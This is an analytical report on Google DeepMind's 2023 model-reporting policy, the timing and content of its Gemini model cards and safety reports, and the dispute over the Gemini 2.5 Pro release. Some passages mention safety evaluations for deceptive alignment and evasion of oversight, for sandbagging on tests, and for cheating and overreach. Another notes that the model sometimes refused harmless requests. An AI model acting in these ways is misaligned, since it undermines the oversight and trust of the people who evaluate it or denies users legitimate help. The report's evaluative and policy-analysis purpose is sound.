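# Google DeepMind's 2023 pledge on model reporting and sharing with governments

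## What Google DeepMind wrote in October 2023, and what it had been asked

Google DeepMind is Google's AI laboratory and makes its Gemini models. On 27 October 2023, five days before the UK government opened an international AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, the company published an account of its safety policies at the request of the British technology secretary. One section, "Model Reporting and Information Sharing", covers what Google DeepMind tells users, developers and governments about its models. Most of the section describes what Google was already doing, and its few statements about the future leave the details open, though people usually call it a pledge.

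Google made firmer promises in its voluntary commitments to the White House in July 2023 and in the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which it signed at the Seoul summit in May 2024. In an open letter, the campaign group PauseAI UK (2025) accused Google DeepMind of breaking its word over the release of Gemini 2.5 Pro, basing the accusation on the Seoul commitments rather than the October 2023 policy.

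### The request

Ministers began formal talks with other countries and with AI companies on 4 September 2023. *UK Artificial Intelligence Policy Update* (2023), a statement to Parliament two weeks later, listed five objectives for the summit. One was to work out what individual organisations should do to make frontier AI safer. Frontier AI means general-purpose models at or near the most capable level of their time. Also in September, Michelle Donelan, the Secretary of State for Science, Innovation and Technology, asked the leading developers to set out their safety policies.

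The request covered nine areas, which the government lists on the company-policies page of *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023). They included model reporting, testing, security, the monitoring of misuse, controls on training data, and "responsible capability scaling", under which a company decides in advance which dangers would make it slow down or stop. The UK Government's press release of 27 October, *Leading frontier AI companies publish safety policies*, named six companies that had answered: Google DeepMind, Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta. The government's web page also lists a seventh, the start-up Inflection. It was a late addition, according to *Thoughts on the AI Safety Summit company policy requests and responses* (2023), a commentary by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants an indefinite pause on progress towards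 human-level AI.

Google DeepMind wrote that Donelan had asked about seven areas, but she had asked about nine. Its reply has material on all nine under eight headings, followed by a long closing part on the benefits of AI.

### What the government listed under model reporting

On the day the companies' answers appeared, the government published a companion paper, *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023), with practices for each of the nine areas. Its case for model reporting starts from a "large information asymmetry", in which developers know far more about their models than the people who use or oversee them. The government wanted AI to come with something like the leaflets in medicines and the nutritional information on food, though governments would see more than the public.

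Some of the proposed information concerns the company as a whole rather than a particular model. A developer could explain to government authorities how it assesses and reduces risk and how its internal governance works, perhaps updating this every year. It could also report security and safety incidents, including near misses.

The rest concerns specific models. Before training, the developer would give the authorities a high-level description of the planned model, its data and the maximum computing power, and explain why the training run is safe enough to go ahead. During training, it would report significant changes and the results of evaluations, including any dangerous capabilities and whether it had expected them. At deployment, it would give the authorities and the public details of the model, its risks and the steps taken against them.

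Only the authorities would get this last set in full. The public version could be a "transparency report (such as a model card)", from which the developer removes commercial secrets and anything that exposes a weakness or helps to spread a dangerous capability. In the government's example, a summary of a model's results on tests for dangerous capabilities may be suitable for the public, but the detailed technique for drawing out those capabilities may not be. Other AI companies, outside evaluators and developers who build on the model would each receive a selection suited to them.

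None of this was binding. The UK Government described the paper as a "potential menu" and wrote that it was not "suggesting or mandating any particular combination of policies". It thought companies were best placed to decide which practices applied to them, and it listed some of the reporting practices for future consideration. It also admitted that the right government bodies to receive such information might not exist yet. Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, had announced the UK's AI Safety Institute only the day before the paper was published.

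### Model cards and technical reports

The government gave the model card as its example of a reporting practice already in use, and Google had a good claim to have originated it. *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018) proposed that every released model come with a one- or two-page record; eight of the nine authors gave Google addresses. The card would state who made the model and when, what it is and isn't for, how its makers tested it and on what data, how it performed, and what ethical concerns and caveats remain.

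"Model Cards for Model Reporting" was written with fairness in mind. Commercial face-recognition systems had made more errors on darker-skinned women, and this was discovered only after the systems were in use. The paper therefore called for results broken down by group, and illustrated the idea with cards for a smile detector and a toxic-comment detector. A card did not have to "reveal proprietary training techniques", and the paper acknowledged that describing the training data might not be possible in practice. Unlike a smile detector, a general-purpose language model has no single intended use, so its developer has a good deal of discretion over what the card should cover.

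A technical report is a longer research paper in which developers explain how they built a model or family of models and how it performed on tests. In the early 2020s, the report could include the model card. *Scaling Language Models* (2021), DeepMind's paper on its language model Gopher, has the model card as an appendix starting on page 49, and its table of contents lists sections past page 110. Google later began publishing the two separately, so one can appear without the other.

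### Google DeepMind's section, passage by passage

The quotations come from an unofficial plain-text copy of the reply, collected in September 2024 and held by AGORA, an online archive of AI policy documents. The copy may be missing footnotes and tables, according to AGORA.

Google DeepMind (2023) began by agreeing that sharing information about the capabilities, opportunities and potential risks of models is "critical to enable their responsible use". It then described its standing in science, noting that Google and Google DeepMind together had the largest share of the hundred most cited AI papers of 2022, and that other researchers had cited the paper on AlphaFold, its system for predicting the shapes of proteins, more than 14,000 times. This record shows openness of a kind, but a government cannot learn from a paper on protein structure what a new language model can do.

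The next part, on documentation, is the most solid. The company noted that its researchers had helped to create model cards and data sheets (the equivalent for datasets). It said it had published model cards for "many of our leading models" within longer technical papers, and named two, Gopher and Google's PaLM. Even as a description of the past, "many" does not cover every leading model. The company said it had also published accounts of its approach to responsibility for AlphaFold and PaLM 2.

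Google DeepMind wrote that it was "working to evolve our disclosure practices for upcoming frontier models", for instance by identifying further information that might be useful in model cards. The purpose was "to continue to provide appropriate external awareness" of the safety of its work. It did not list what the new cards would contain or give a date by which they would change.

The company qualified this directly afterwards, writing that what to share with whom is "an active discussion in the AI community" and that some information may be better kept inside the company or given only to product developers. It expected the format of model cards to change, perhaps with separate templates for internal and public use. This is compatible with the government's idea of a fuller and a shorter version, except that in Google DeepMind's example the fuller version stays within the company.

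The remainder is about developers and policymakers. The company offered developers who build on Google's models recommended practices and, through its cloud service, documentation on safe deployment and on the models' limitations. For policymakers, it mentioned sharing information about the performance of its systems, and various best practices, at bodies such as the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) and the US president's council of science advisers. It had also worked with the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) on that agency's framework for managing AI risk. These contacts with governments were about AI in general, and the company did not mention giving any of these bodies a report on a particular model before release.

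### The list and the answer side by side

The table sets the practices in the government's paper against Google DeepMind's section on model reporting.

| Practice the government listed | What Google DeepMind's section has on it | Kind of statement |
|---|---|---|
| Explain risk assessment and mitigation to governments and other AI companies | Shares "various best practices" with policymakers and at industry bodies; has published accounts of its approach for AlphaFold and PaLM 2 | Practice described, in general terms |
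| Explain internal governance to governments, with regular updates | – | Nothing |
| Report incidents and near misses to governments | – | Nothing |
| Before training: give governments a description of the model and a safety justification | – | Nothing |
| During training: update governments on changes and evaluation results | – | Nothing |
| At deployment: give governments the full information | – | Nothing |
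| At deployment: publish a transparency report such as a model card | Has published cards for "many" leading models; is looking for information to add | Practice described, and an intention |
| Share lessons with other AI companies | Publishes research, attends conferences, takes part in industry bodies | Practice described |
| Give outside evaluators what they need for tests and audits | – | Nothing |
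| Inform those who build on the model | Documentation, recommended practices, known limitations | Practice described |
| Set a policy on what to share with whom | An "active discussion"; expects separate internal and public templates | Expectation |

Six of the eleven rows are empty, and five of those six concern governments. Dividing the government's list differently would change the count, but the gaps would be in the same places. In the October 2023 policy, Google DeepMind did not promise to publish a model card for every model, set a deadline for publishing one, or commit to giving any government information about a model before release.

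The government published its detailed list on the same day as the answers, so an empty row in the comparison is not a refusal. Google DeepMind was answering a letter, and may or may not have seen the list in draft. Other parts of its reply are also relevant to the list. The company described giving selected researchers access to one of its models. It presented the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body it had just founded with Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI, as a place for "information sharing among companies and governments". The Forum's members had begun to sketch a process for telling one another about dangerous capabilities, and Google DeepMind was considering "disclosures to appropriate stakeholders" as one safeguard for riskier models. Counting these passages would add intentions to a few of the empty rows, but no commitment to report to a government.

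The best reason to call the section a pledge anyway is the word "continue". If a company tells a minister that it publishes model cards and means to continue keeping outsiders aware of the safety of its frontier models, the minister can fairly expect cards for the next ones, and the company would owe an explanation if it stopped publishing them. But that expectation concerns only the general practice. The text gives no way to tell whether a card that is a month late, or half the usual length, falls short of "appropriate".

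Google DeepMind used the language of commitment elsewhere in its reply, but not about model reporting. In the introduction it wrote that it had "committed publicly" to the measures agreed with the US government in July, and in the part on Google's AI Principles it referred to "commitments that we pledge to uphold". In the introduction it also separated the minister's questions about processes already in place from those about practices it was "currently building or exploring", and described the reply as a "snapshot" of some of its priorities.

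Readers at the time disagreed about how good the reply was, but largely agreed that it bound the company to little. For *Rapid review finds leading AI companies are not meeting UK Government best practice*, Ó hÉigeartaigh, Lannquist and colleagues had 15 researchers score six companies against the 42 practices in the government's paper, with two points for a practice clearly met and one for "maybe". Google DeepMind got 75%, level with Microsoft and behind Anthropic's 82%, but that figure covers all nine areas and the scoring was lenient towards vague answers. The reviewers found that none of the six did particularly well on sharing information with government authorities, so the empty rows in the table are not unique to Google. In *On Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz thought Google DeepMind's document was better than none, but found "nothing binding" in its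 plans for handling more capable models and only "the right generic things" in the rest.

At MIRI, Nate Soares at first considered the reply close to "low-content corporate platitudes" and ranked it below Microsoft's. Matthew Gray, who had read the policies more closely, persuaded him to rank it above Microsoft's because it at least named catastrophic dangers such as bioweapons. Gray complained, however, that Google DeepMind kept changing the subject to scientific progress. In discussing how it monitored misuse, for example, the company reported how many researchers had benefited from AlphaFold. The citation counts in the model-reporting section seem to be another example. Gray also doubted that anyone could learn much from such documents alone, since there is little to evaluate in a written answer unless the company disputes the request or says something plainly foolish. He thought a meaningful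 judgement would have to draw on the companies' track records.

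## When Google published its model cards and safety reports, and what they contained

In October 2023, Google DeepMind set no dates for its disclosures. Google's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card*, dated 16 April 2025, opens with a rough timetable. Google wrote that model cards were meant to give essential information on its models, including their known limitations and safety performance. It would publish a detailed technical report "once per model family's release", with the next to come after the 2.5 series was generally available. It would also publish separate reports on its tests for dangerous capabilities "at regular cadences", including one "coming soon".

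Google typically labels a new model "experimental" first, then "preview", and finally "generally available" when it considers the model ready for businesses to build on. The public may already have access at the experimental stage, as it did with Gemini 2.5 Pro, so people can use a model for months before its technical report is due. Google did not specify a release stage for its reports on dangerous capabilities.

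Nor did Google specify when the card itself is due, but its practice offers a clue. The company's online index, Google DeepMind's *Model cards*, has no entry for Gemini 2.0 Pro, and a footnote gives the apparent reason: Google released that model "as an experimental model only". It seems that an experimental release did not by itself call for a card. (The parliamentarians' complaint about Gemini 2.5 Pro depends partly on whether such a release counts as deployment.)

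Publishing one technical report per model family can also delay reporting on the family's earlier models. Google's technical report *Gemini 2.5*, dated 17 June 2025, covers Gemini 2.0 Flash as well as the 2.5 models. Google had made 2.0 Flash generally available on 5 February, more than four months earlier.

### Gemini 2.5 Pro, March to June 2025

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public as an experimental model on 25 March 2025, without a model card. On 2 April a spokesperson told Fortune (2025) that the model had been through "pre-release testing" and that a report with more safety information, along with model cards, was "forthcoming". Google had still not published a card when the magazine published its article a week later.

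Google published the first model card on 16 April, 22 days after releasing the model. Press reports differ on its length, giving figures from six to eight pages. A third-party copy of the original has a cover and seven numbered pages, the last containing little more than a list of six safety measures. Much of the card covers performance, including a full-page table that compares the model with five rivals on 12 benchmarks of reasoning, coding and other skills.

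The card's only reference to dangerous capability testing is one item in a list of the kinds of testing Google had done. That item mentions evaluations under the Frontier Safety Framework, Google DeepMind's own policy for finding and handling severe risks from its models. Google gave no results from these evaluations and mentioned no testers from outside the company. People outside the team that developed the model carried out the card's "assurance evaluations", which is a weaker kind of independence than external testing.

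The card does include more routine safety results, from five automated tests of whether the model broke Google's content rules, followed instructions safely and refused requests in a suitable tone. Google reported these only as changes from an older model, Gemini 1.5 Pro. For example, violations in response to text prompts were down by 3.6%. Without the starting rate, readers cannot work out how often the new model broke the rules. The main safety limitations Google named were that the model sometimes refused harmless requests and could sound "preachy".

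Fortune reported that Kevin Bankston, an adviser on AI governance at the Center for Democracy & Technology, criticised the card as "meager" and worrisome. He also feared that "once per model family" might mean no separate evaluation results for versions Google had tuned for particular purposes, such as coding or cybersecurity, even though tuning can change a model's behaviour markedly. Other companies also published little that month. According to the same article, Meta's card for Llama 4 was about as long and detailed as Google's, and OpenAI issued no safety report for GPT-4.1, saying it was not a frontier model.

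Calling the card "meager" seems fair, since it was supposed to inform people about severe risks. It had most of the headings that Mitchell and colleagues proposed in 2018, but a reader worried about cyberattacks or biological weapons would have learned only that Google had run some tests.

Google issued a version with specific results on 28 April, 34 days after the release. The 9 May update gives the results for the March model alongside a partial update for a newer build. It covers four areas: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons; cybersecurity; machine-learning research; and deceptive alignment, here meaning whether a model could evade human oversight. For each area, the Frontier Safety Framework defines critical capability levels, at which a model could cause severe harm unless the company adds safeguards.

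Google also sets an "alert threshold" well below each critical level. If a model stays under the alert threshold, Google assumes that models developed before the next round of tests will stay under the critical level. The company can therefore rely partly on tests of a model's predecessor. It wrote that its evaluations of Gemini 2.0 had given it confidence that Gemini 2.5 was unlikely to reach any critical level. This approach depends on capabilities growing fairly smoothly from one model to the next.

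Google concluded that Gemini 2.5 Pro had not reached any of the critical levels. But the model had reached the alert threshold for giving significant help to cyber attackers, and Google thought that models might reach the critical level "in the foreseeable future". The company was preparing to test models more often and speed up its work on safeguards. The cyber alert was the card's most important safety finding, and Google published it more than a month after the public began using the model.

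In tests of autonomous hacking, the March model solved 75 of 76 easy challenges, 10 of 13 medium ones and one of 13 hard ones. It also solved two of five challenges on acting stealthily and two of 11 on awareness of its own situation. For CBRN weapons, Google relied on a qualitative judgement that the model gave accurate and detailed technical help but could not reliably get a user through the hardest stages. Google repeated only some of the cybersecurity tests on the newer build and relied on the March results for the other three areas.

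The May version's section on CBRN weapons mentions outside testers, but Google reported "solely on internal evaluations" there. Google's own tests did not include open-ended questions about chemistry. Google noted that the outside testers did cover chemistry but left out their findings, so readers got no results from open-ended testing on chemical weapons.

The everyday safety figures also changed between April and May, though they describe the same model:

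| Automated test of the March 2025 model, compared with Gemini 1.5 Pro | Card of 16 April | Card of 9 May |
|---|---|---|
| Rule violations, text prompts | −3.6% | −7.0% |
| Rule violations, several languages | −2.1% | −2.14% |
| Rule violations, image prompts | −4.2% | −0.8% |
| Tone of refusals | +5.7% | +5.7% |
| Following instructions safely | +12.6% | +4.3% |

Google said that it had improved its evaluations and that the new figures were not directly comparable with earlier cards. Improving the evaluations was reasonable, but the model's gain on image prompts shrank by four-fifths when Google changed the test. Figures this sensitive to the method are weak evidence about a model's safety, and Google published little about the method.

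In April Google called the model "Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview", although the benchmark scores came from the experimental version of 25 March. In May it relabelled the same results "Gemini 2.5 Pro Experimental (03-25)". The experimental and preview versions were evidently similar enough for the same results to be used for both.

Google had also revised the schedule by 9 May. It still announced a technical report for each model family at the start of the card, but it had removed the sentence about separate reports on dangerous capabilities and put the results on those capabilities in the card instead.

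The technical report is dated 17 June, the day Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro generally available and 84 days after the public first had access. This was in line with Google's stated schedule. The index dates the model card to 27 June, so people who had used the model since March waited about three months for the full set of documents.

### The main releases since December 2024

Google's index gives the date Google last updated each model card, which may be later than the date it first published the card. If Google last updated a card on the day it released the model, the card was out by that day. For Gemini 2.0 Flash, the index gives only an upper limit on the delay between the model's release and the card's publication.

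| Model | First release outside Google | Card | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 11 December 2024 (experimental); 5 February 2025 (general availability) | By 15 April 2025 | At most 125 days from the first date, 69 from the second |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 25 March 2025 (experimental) | 16 April 2025; dangerous-capability results on 28 April | 22 days; 34 days for the results |
| Gemini 2.5 Deep Think | 1 August 2025 | 1 August 2025 | None |
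| Gemini 3 Pro | 18 November 2025 (preview) | 18 November 2025 | None |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 19 February 2026 (preview) | 19 February 2026 | None |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 30 September 2026 (selected cyber defenders); 13 October 2026 (everyone) | By 13 October 2026 | At most 13 days from the first date, none from the second |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 28 October 2026 (selected cyber defenders); 10 November 2026 (subscribers, paying developers and businesses) | Not in the index on 23 November 2026 | Not established |
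| Gemini 4 Neon | 18 November 2026 | Not in the index on 23 November 2026 | Not established |

After the trouble over Gemini 2.5 Pro, Google published its next three cards for major models on time. Google's *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* (2025) has the same date as the release of Deep Think, a version of Gemini 2.5 that spends longer on hard problems. The index also has a separate card for Gemini 2.5 Computer Use, a version that operates a computer. These cards partly address Bankston's worry about variants, but he was concerned about dangerous-capability tests, and a separate card need not contain a full new set of them.

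Google put its *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025) online some hours before the model's release and then took it down, according to a note on a mirror copy. In the introduction, Google wrote that it had included more essential information than in previous cards, and hoped that more detail on training data, distribution and intended uses would help developers. It also published a separate report on the model under the Frontier Safety Framework, returning to the format it had announced in April and dropped in May. In that report, Google explained that it used public literature, case studies, expert surveys and its own experts' judgement to choose which CBRN scenarios to worry about, and acknowledged that its estimates of harm were "highly uncertain".

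Google published the documents for Gemini 3 Pro while the model was still in preview. Three months later, it published the *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026) on the day of that model's preview release. For these two models, at least, Google no longer waited until after the preview to publish safety information. By the time of the 3.1 card, the opening passage of the cards no longer mentioned a technical report for each model family.

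### Gemini 4 and the staged releases

Google released the Gemini 4 models Argon and Carbon in a new way. It announced Argon on 30 September 2026, and Riley (2026) reported that day, in *Google's new frontier AI model Gemini 4 Argon goes to cybersecurity defenders*, that cybersecurity defenders would get it first. Kovacs (2026), in *Google Launches Gemini 4 Argon With Guardrail-Free Access for Vetted Defenders*, described them as a select group in Google's Fairwind Program. They got the model without its cybersecurity guardrails, the restrictions that normally stop it from helping with hacking. Zorz (2026), in *Google says Gemini 4 Argon can find and patch critical software flaws*, wrote that developers, businesses and consumers would have to wait.

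They waited 13 days, until Google opened the model to all these groups on 13 October (Kavukcuoglu, 2026, *Gemini 4 Argon*). The index gives the same date for Argon's card, so the general public got the model and its card on the same day. Google's account of its safety work, *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026), also appeared that day. The defenders may have had the model for up to 13 days before Google published a card, but an earlier version of the card could have existed.

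A staged release can give Google a reason to delay the part of a safety report that describes the public version's safeguards, since it may still be adjusting these while a small group tries the model. *Google unveils Gemini 4 Carbon, retaking the world's no. 1 spot* (Franzen, 2026) reported that Google limited access to Carbon at first to gather feedback and "iterate on guardrails" before a broad release. But this would not justify holding back the results of capability tests, since these are most relevant when people outside the company are using the model with fewer restrictions.

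The argument no longer applies once a model is on general sale. Google widened access to Carbon on 10 November (Kavukcuoglu, 2026, *Gemini 4 Carbon is now available*). Subscribers to its AI Ultra plan, which starts at $100 a month in the United States, could use the model in the Gemini app and in Google Search (Keverenge, 2026, *Google rolls out Gemini 4 Carbon to AI Ultra subscribers*). Thirteen days later, the index still had no entry for Carbon. It also had none for Neon, five days after that model's release.

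Google may still have published cards for them, since the index only links to files stored elsewhere, and the Gemini 3 Pro card was online before Google announced it. Google might also regard the Argon report as covering closely related models, much as the Gemini 2.5 technical report covered a whole family. However, Google gave Gemini 3.1 Pro its own card on the day of release, and Carbon was a stronger model than Argon. On 23 November, the index had nothing on the risks of Carbon.

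### The Argon report compared with the first 2.5 Pro card

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) is at least 92 pages long, according to its contents list. Its chapter on CBRN weapons is about 12 pages, longer than the entire first model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro, published in April 2025.

| Subject | First Gemini 2.5 Pro card, April 2025 | Gemini 4 Argon report, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
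| Length | Cover and seven pages | At least 92 pages |
| CBRN weapons and cyberattacks | Mentions that tests took place | A chapter on each, with threat models and assessments against critical capability levels |
| Harmful manipulation of people | Nothing | A chapter of about 15 pages |
| Loss of human control | Nothing | Assessments of the model's capabilities, its alignment and its role in AI research |
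| Safeguards against misuse | A short list of methods | Tests of what the safeguards cover and how well they resist attempts to get round them |
| Testing by outsiders | Nothing | A general part, and one each for CBRN weapons, cybersecurity and manipulation |
| Special access | Nothing | A part on the Fairwind Program |

Some of the new topics hardly featured in the 2025 card. The CBRN chapter covers "evaluation awareness and deliberate underperformance", the possibility that a model recognises a test and does worse on purpose, which would make it look safer than it is. Another part of the report covers cheating and overreach. Google also looked at whether Argon is speeding up AI research. It found no significant acceleration of the whole process, but found that AI was automating some components while humans remained involved.

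The sections on outside testing run about a page each, and Google's own assessments take up far more space. The April 2025 card didn't mention outside testing, and Google withheld the outside testers' CBRN results from the May version.

Comparing what people could read when each model became open to everyone is fairer than comparing a card with a full safety report, which makes the later document look better. Gemini 2.5 Pro had no card for the first 22 days and no published dangerous-capability results for the first 34. Argon had a card and a long safety post on the same day, and a report from the same month covers severe risks in detail.

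### What California now requires

Google's publication of safety information is no longer entirely voluntary. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on 1 January 2026. It applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, a threshold that Google's flagship models very probably exceed. They must publish a transparency report before or when they deploy a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an existing one.

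The basic report includes facts such as the release date, the intended uses and any restrictions on use. A developer with annual revenue above $500 million, such as Google, must also summarize its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results and how much outside evaluators took part. It can put all this in a model card. The law allows a company to remove trade secrets and information whose release would endanger security. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

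SB 53 requires a report at release, but a much shorter one than Google's Argon report would satisfy the law. The first 2.5 Pro card would not have met the requirements even if Google had published it on 25 March, because it has no results on catastrophic risks and nothing on outside evaluators. The law cannot fully explain Google's better timing, because Google published the Deep Think card on the day of release in August 2025, before the governor had signed the bill, and the Gemini 3 Pro documents in November, before the law took effect.

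Under the act, labels such as "experimental" and "preview" do not affect whether a model counts as deployed. Deploying a model means making it available to a third party for use, unless the main purpose is to develop or evaluate the model. Cyber defenders who use Argon or Carbon to find flaws in their own software appear to be using it in this sense, though Google could argue that the early stage was mainly a trial. If the defenders' access counted as deployment, the reports were due on 30 September for Argon and 28 October for Carbon. The trial argument would have stopped applying to Carbon on 10 November, when Google began selling access to the model.

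## Whether the Gemini 2.5 Pro release broke a promise

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025, when SB 53 was nine months away, so the case against the company rests on voluntary promises. Critics pointed to the White House commitments of July 2023, the G7 code of conduct of October 2023, and the Seoul commitments of May 2024. Google fell short most clearly in explaining who outside the company had tested the model. The complaint that it reported too late is weaker, because none of the three documents contains a deadline.

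### What Google had promised

The most specific promise on reporting is in the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), under which companies would "publish reports for all new significant model public releases within scope". Each report should cover the company's safety evaluations, significant limits on the model's performance, risks to society such as bias, and the results of adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model misbehave. Companies could withhold findings on dangerous capabilities if disclosing them would be irresponsible. The promise applied only to models more powerful overall than the industry frontier. The document gave GPT-4 and Google's PaLM 2 as examples of that frontier.

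The G7's *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems* is voluntary guidance, most of it phrased as what developers "should" do. They should publish transparency reports with "meaningful information for all new significant releases", and the suggested contents are close to the White House list. They should also test their systems at several points, particularly before deployment. Google was among the companies that committed to comply with the code, according to *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report* (Nolan and Kahn, 2025).

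The Seoul commitments date from 21 May 2024, though TIME and Nolan (2025), in *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’*, wrongly put the summit in February. The wording here is from AGORA's unofficial copy, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). Before the numbered paragraphs, the companies affirmed that they would "publicly report model or system capabilities, limitations", and suitable and unsuitable uses. This repeats the heading of the White House promise almost word for word but omits the list of what reports should contain. The UK government presented the Seoul commitments as building on the American ones and the G7 code, so it seems fair to use those longer texts to interpret the Seoul wording.

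Three of the numbered paragraphs matter for Gemini 2.5 Pro:

- **Paragraph I:** companies will assess a model's risks throughout its life, "including before deploying" it. They should also consider outside evaluations "as appropriate", for example by independent testers or their home governments.
- **Paragraph VII:** companies will be publicly transparent about how they carry out the earlier paragraphs, unless this would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets out of proportion to the benefit.
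- **Paragraph VIII:** companies will explain "how, if at all, external actors, such as governments" take part in assessing the risks of their models.

### The letter and Google's answers

Nolan and Kahn reported on 9 April 2025 that Google appeared to have broken all three sets of promises. PauseAI, the campaign group behind the later letter, focused on the Seoul promises. In *Google DeepMind's Broken Promises*, it set out its case and called a protest for 30 June, expecting more than 100 people. Its volunteers also emailed their members of Parliament.

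PauseAI UK's *Letter to Sir Demis Hassabis* (2025), addressed to Google DeepMind's chief executive, followed on 29 August. TIME counted 60 parliamentarians among the signatories, including Des Browne, a former defence secretary, and Beeban Kidron, a digital rights campaigner. The number of parliamentarians has since grown to 63, with 36 at Westminster and 27 in the devolved legislatures of Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland.

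The signatories accused Google of a "failure to honour" the Seoul commitments, particularly paragraph VIII. They wrote that Google had released the model without a safety report, and that the model card it eventually published lacked any real detail on outside evaluations. Google had also refused to tell journalists whether government bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) had taken part in testing. The signatories did not cite the White House commitments or the G7 code.

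They asked Google to treat a model as deployed once the public can use it, publish a timetable for safety reports on all future models, and state for each release which government agencies and independent testers were involved and when they tested the model.

On 3 April, Tulsee Doshi, Google's head of product for Gemini, told TechCrunch that Gemini 2.5 Pro had no safety report because the release was "experimental", and that Google had already run safety tests. Two weeks later, a spokesperson called any suggestion that the company had reneged on its commitments "inaccurate" (Kahn and Nolan, 2025, *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro*). On the day of the letter, Google DeepMind told TIME that it was fulfilling its public commitments, "including the Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments".

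### Whether Google had to report by a certain date

Read literally, the promises give Google a good deal of latitude. It promised the White House a report on each significant release, and it published one some weeks afterward. The Seoul line on public reporting is even easier to satisfy. Google's launch post had benchmark results, which are a kind of report on capabilities, and the first model card added some limitations. The Seoul line does not mention risk assessments, although TIME described the companies as having pledged to "publicly report" those too. Risk assessments come under paragraph VII, which has no deadline either.

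According to the White House document, though, the promised reports were meant to help users understand the known capabilities and limitations of the systems "they use or interact with". A report published weeks after release doesn't help the people who use the model in the meantime. The adversarial tests were also meant to establish a model's "fitness for deployment", so a company that runs them before release, as it should, already has the results on release day. And most people who hear a company promise a report on every new model will expect it around the time of release. If Google had something slower in mind, it could have said so in 2023 or 2024, for example by promising a report within two months.

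"At about the time" still need not mean the same day. Allowing a month is arguably reasonable, since a release-day deadline could lead staff to rush their evaluations or put off more important safety work. Under a one-month rule, Google's first card would have been on time and the dangerous-capability results three days late. That is a poor record for a company's most capable model, but the promise set no date, so it is hard to call the delay a clear breach.

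Some people who work on AI risk have a different objection to the letter. They think public release is the wrong moment to focus on, because a company can use a powerful model internally for months before customers see it, and they think most of the danger comes from that internal use. If they're right, even a report on release day comes late. This is a good reason to want a better promise, but Google's promise was about releases, so the objection doesn't affect whether Google kept it.

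### Whether an experimental release counts

Doshi said that Google releases experimental models in a limited way, collects feedback and improves them before the production launch, when it publishes the card. This isn't unreasonable in principle. A model that will change within weeks will soon need a new report, and a small trial exposes few people to any flaws. Google had also indicated at launch that heavier, "production" use would have to wait for paid plans with higher usage limits. The G7 code offers some support, since it asks for test results on a system's fitness for "moving beyond the development stage", and Google could argue that an experimental model has not reached that point.

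However, the trial was large. On 25 March Google offered the model in AI Studio, its tool for developers, and to paying subscribers in the Gemini app. Android Central's *Google is gifting its best AI model yet* reported that by 29 March Google had opened it to free users as well. Google wrote that it wanted to get the model "into more people's hands asap". TIME put the number of free users in the hundreds of millions. When Doshi described experimental releases as limited, this one had been open to all free users for five days.

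The White House commitments also have no exception for experimental models. They cover public releases that are new, significant and beyond the existing frontier. Google called Gemini 2.5 Pro its "most advanced model for complex tasks" and said it led LMArena, a ranking based on people's preferences between models, by a significant margin. Nolan and Kahn thought the commitments almost certainly covered the model, and it is difficult to see how Google could argue otherwise after advertising it in those terms.

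The Seoul text is less clear because it does not define deployment. Google could say that deployment begins at the preview stage or at general availability, but then a company could release an unassessed experimental model to the whole world without breaking paragraph I, which requires companies to assess risks before they deploy a model. Google maintained that it had tested the model before the release, so it needed the experimental label only as a reason for publishing late.

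The possibility that the model might change is a weak reason for publishing late. If Google had finished its tests, it could have published the results with a note saying so. The model's benchmark scores, after all, carried over to the preview version.

Steven Croft, the Bishop of Oxford and a signatory, compared the release to a carmaker inviting the public to drive a new vehicle and report back when the brakes fail. This is somewhat overstated, since Google said it had tested the model. A closer comparison would be a carmaker that says its crash tests went well but doesn't publish the results until the car has been on the road for a month.

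### Whether Google tested first and explained who took part

Google's account of its testing has been hard to check. Kevin Bankston, the governance adviser who called the first card "meager", thought the card's lateness and lack of results suggested that Google had not finished its safety tests when it released the model. He also offered a more charitable explanation, that Google had finished the tests but now withheld results until a model reached all its users. The delay alone doesn't show which explanation is right, because a report takes time to write and approve even after testing ends. PauseAI's *Google’s violation of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments* claimed only that Google had violated the "spirit" of paragraph I.

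Paragraph I of the Seoul text requires a risk assessment, and the letter went beyond that wording when it described this as a commitment to "safety tests". The words "as appropriate" leave the use of outside evaluators largely to the company. Google told TIME that UK AISI received the model only after the public release. But paragraph I did not specifically require Google to consult the British government, because the Seoul text defines a company's home government as that of the country where it has its headquarters, which for Google is the United States.

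Paragraph VIII is another matter. It does not oblige a company to use outside testers, but it does oblige the company to explain whether and how they are involved. Over five months, Google disclosed the following about Gemini 2.5 Pro:

| Date in 2025 | What Google disclosed about outside testing |
|---|---|
| 2 April | Told Fortune about tests before release; did not answer questions about UK or US government testers |
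| 16 April | Nothing in the first model card |
| 28 April | The updated card mentioned outside testers but did not name them |
| 17 June | The technical report neither named them nor stated whether governments were involved, according to PauseAI |
| 29 August | Told TIME that it had shared the model with UK AISI after release, and with outside experts including Apollo Research, Dreadnode and Vaultis |

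PauseAI called this an explicit violation. Google has two possible answers. First, Paragraph VIII refers to the process of assessing risks in general and does not require a separate explanation for every model, so a general account of how the company works with outsiders might be enough. Second, the paragraph does not require companies to name their testers.

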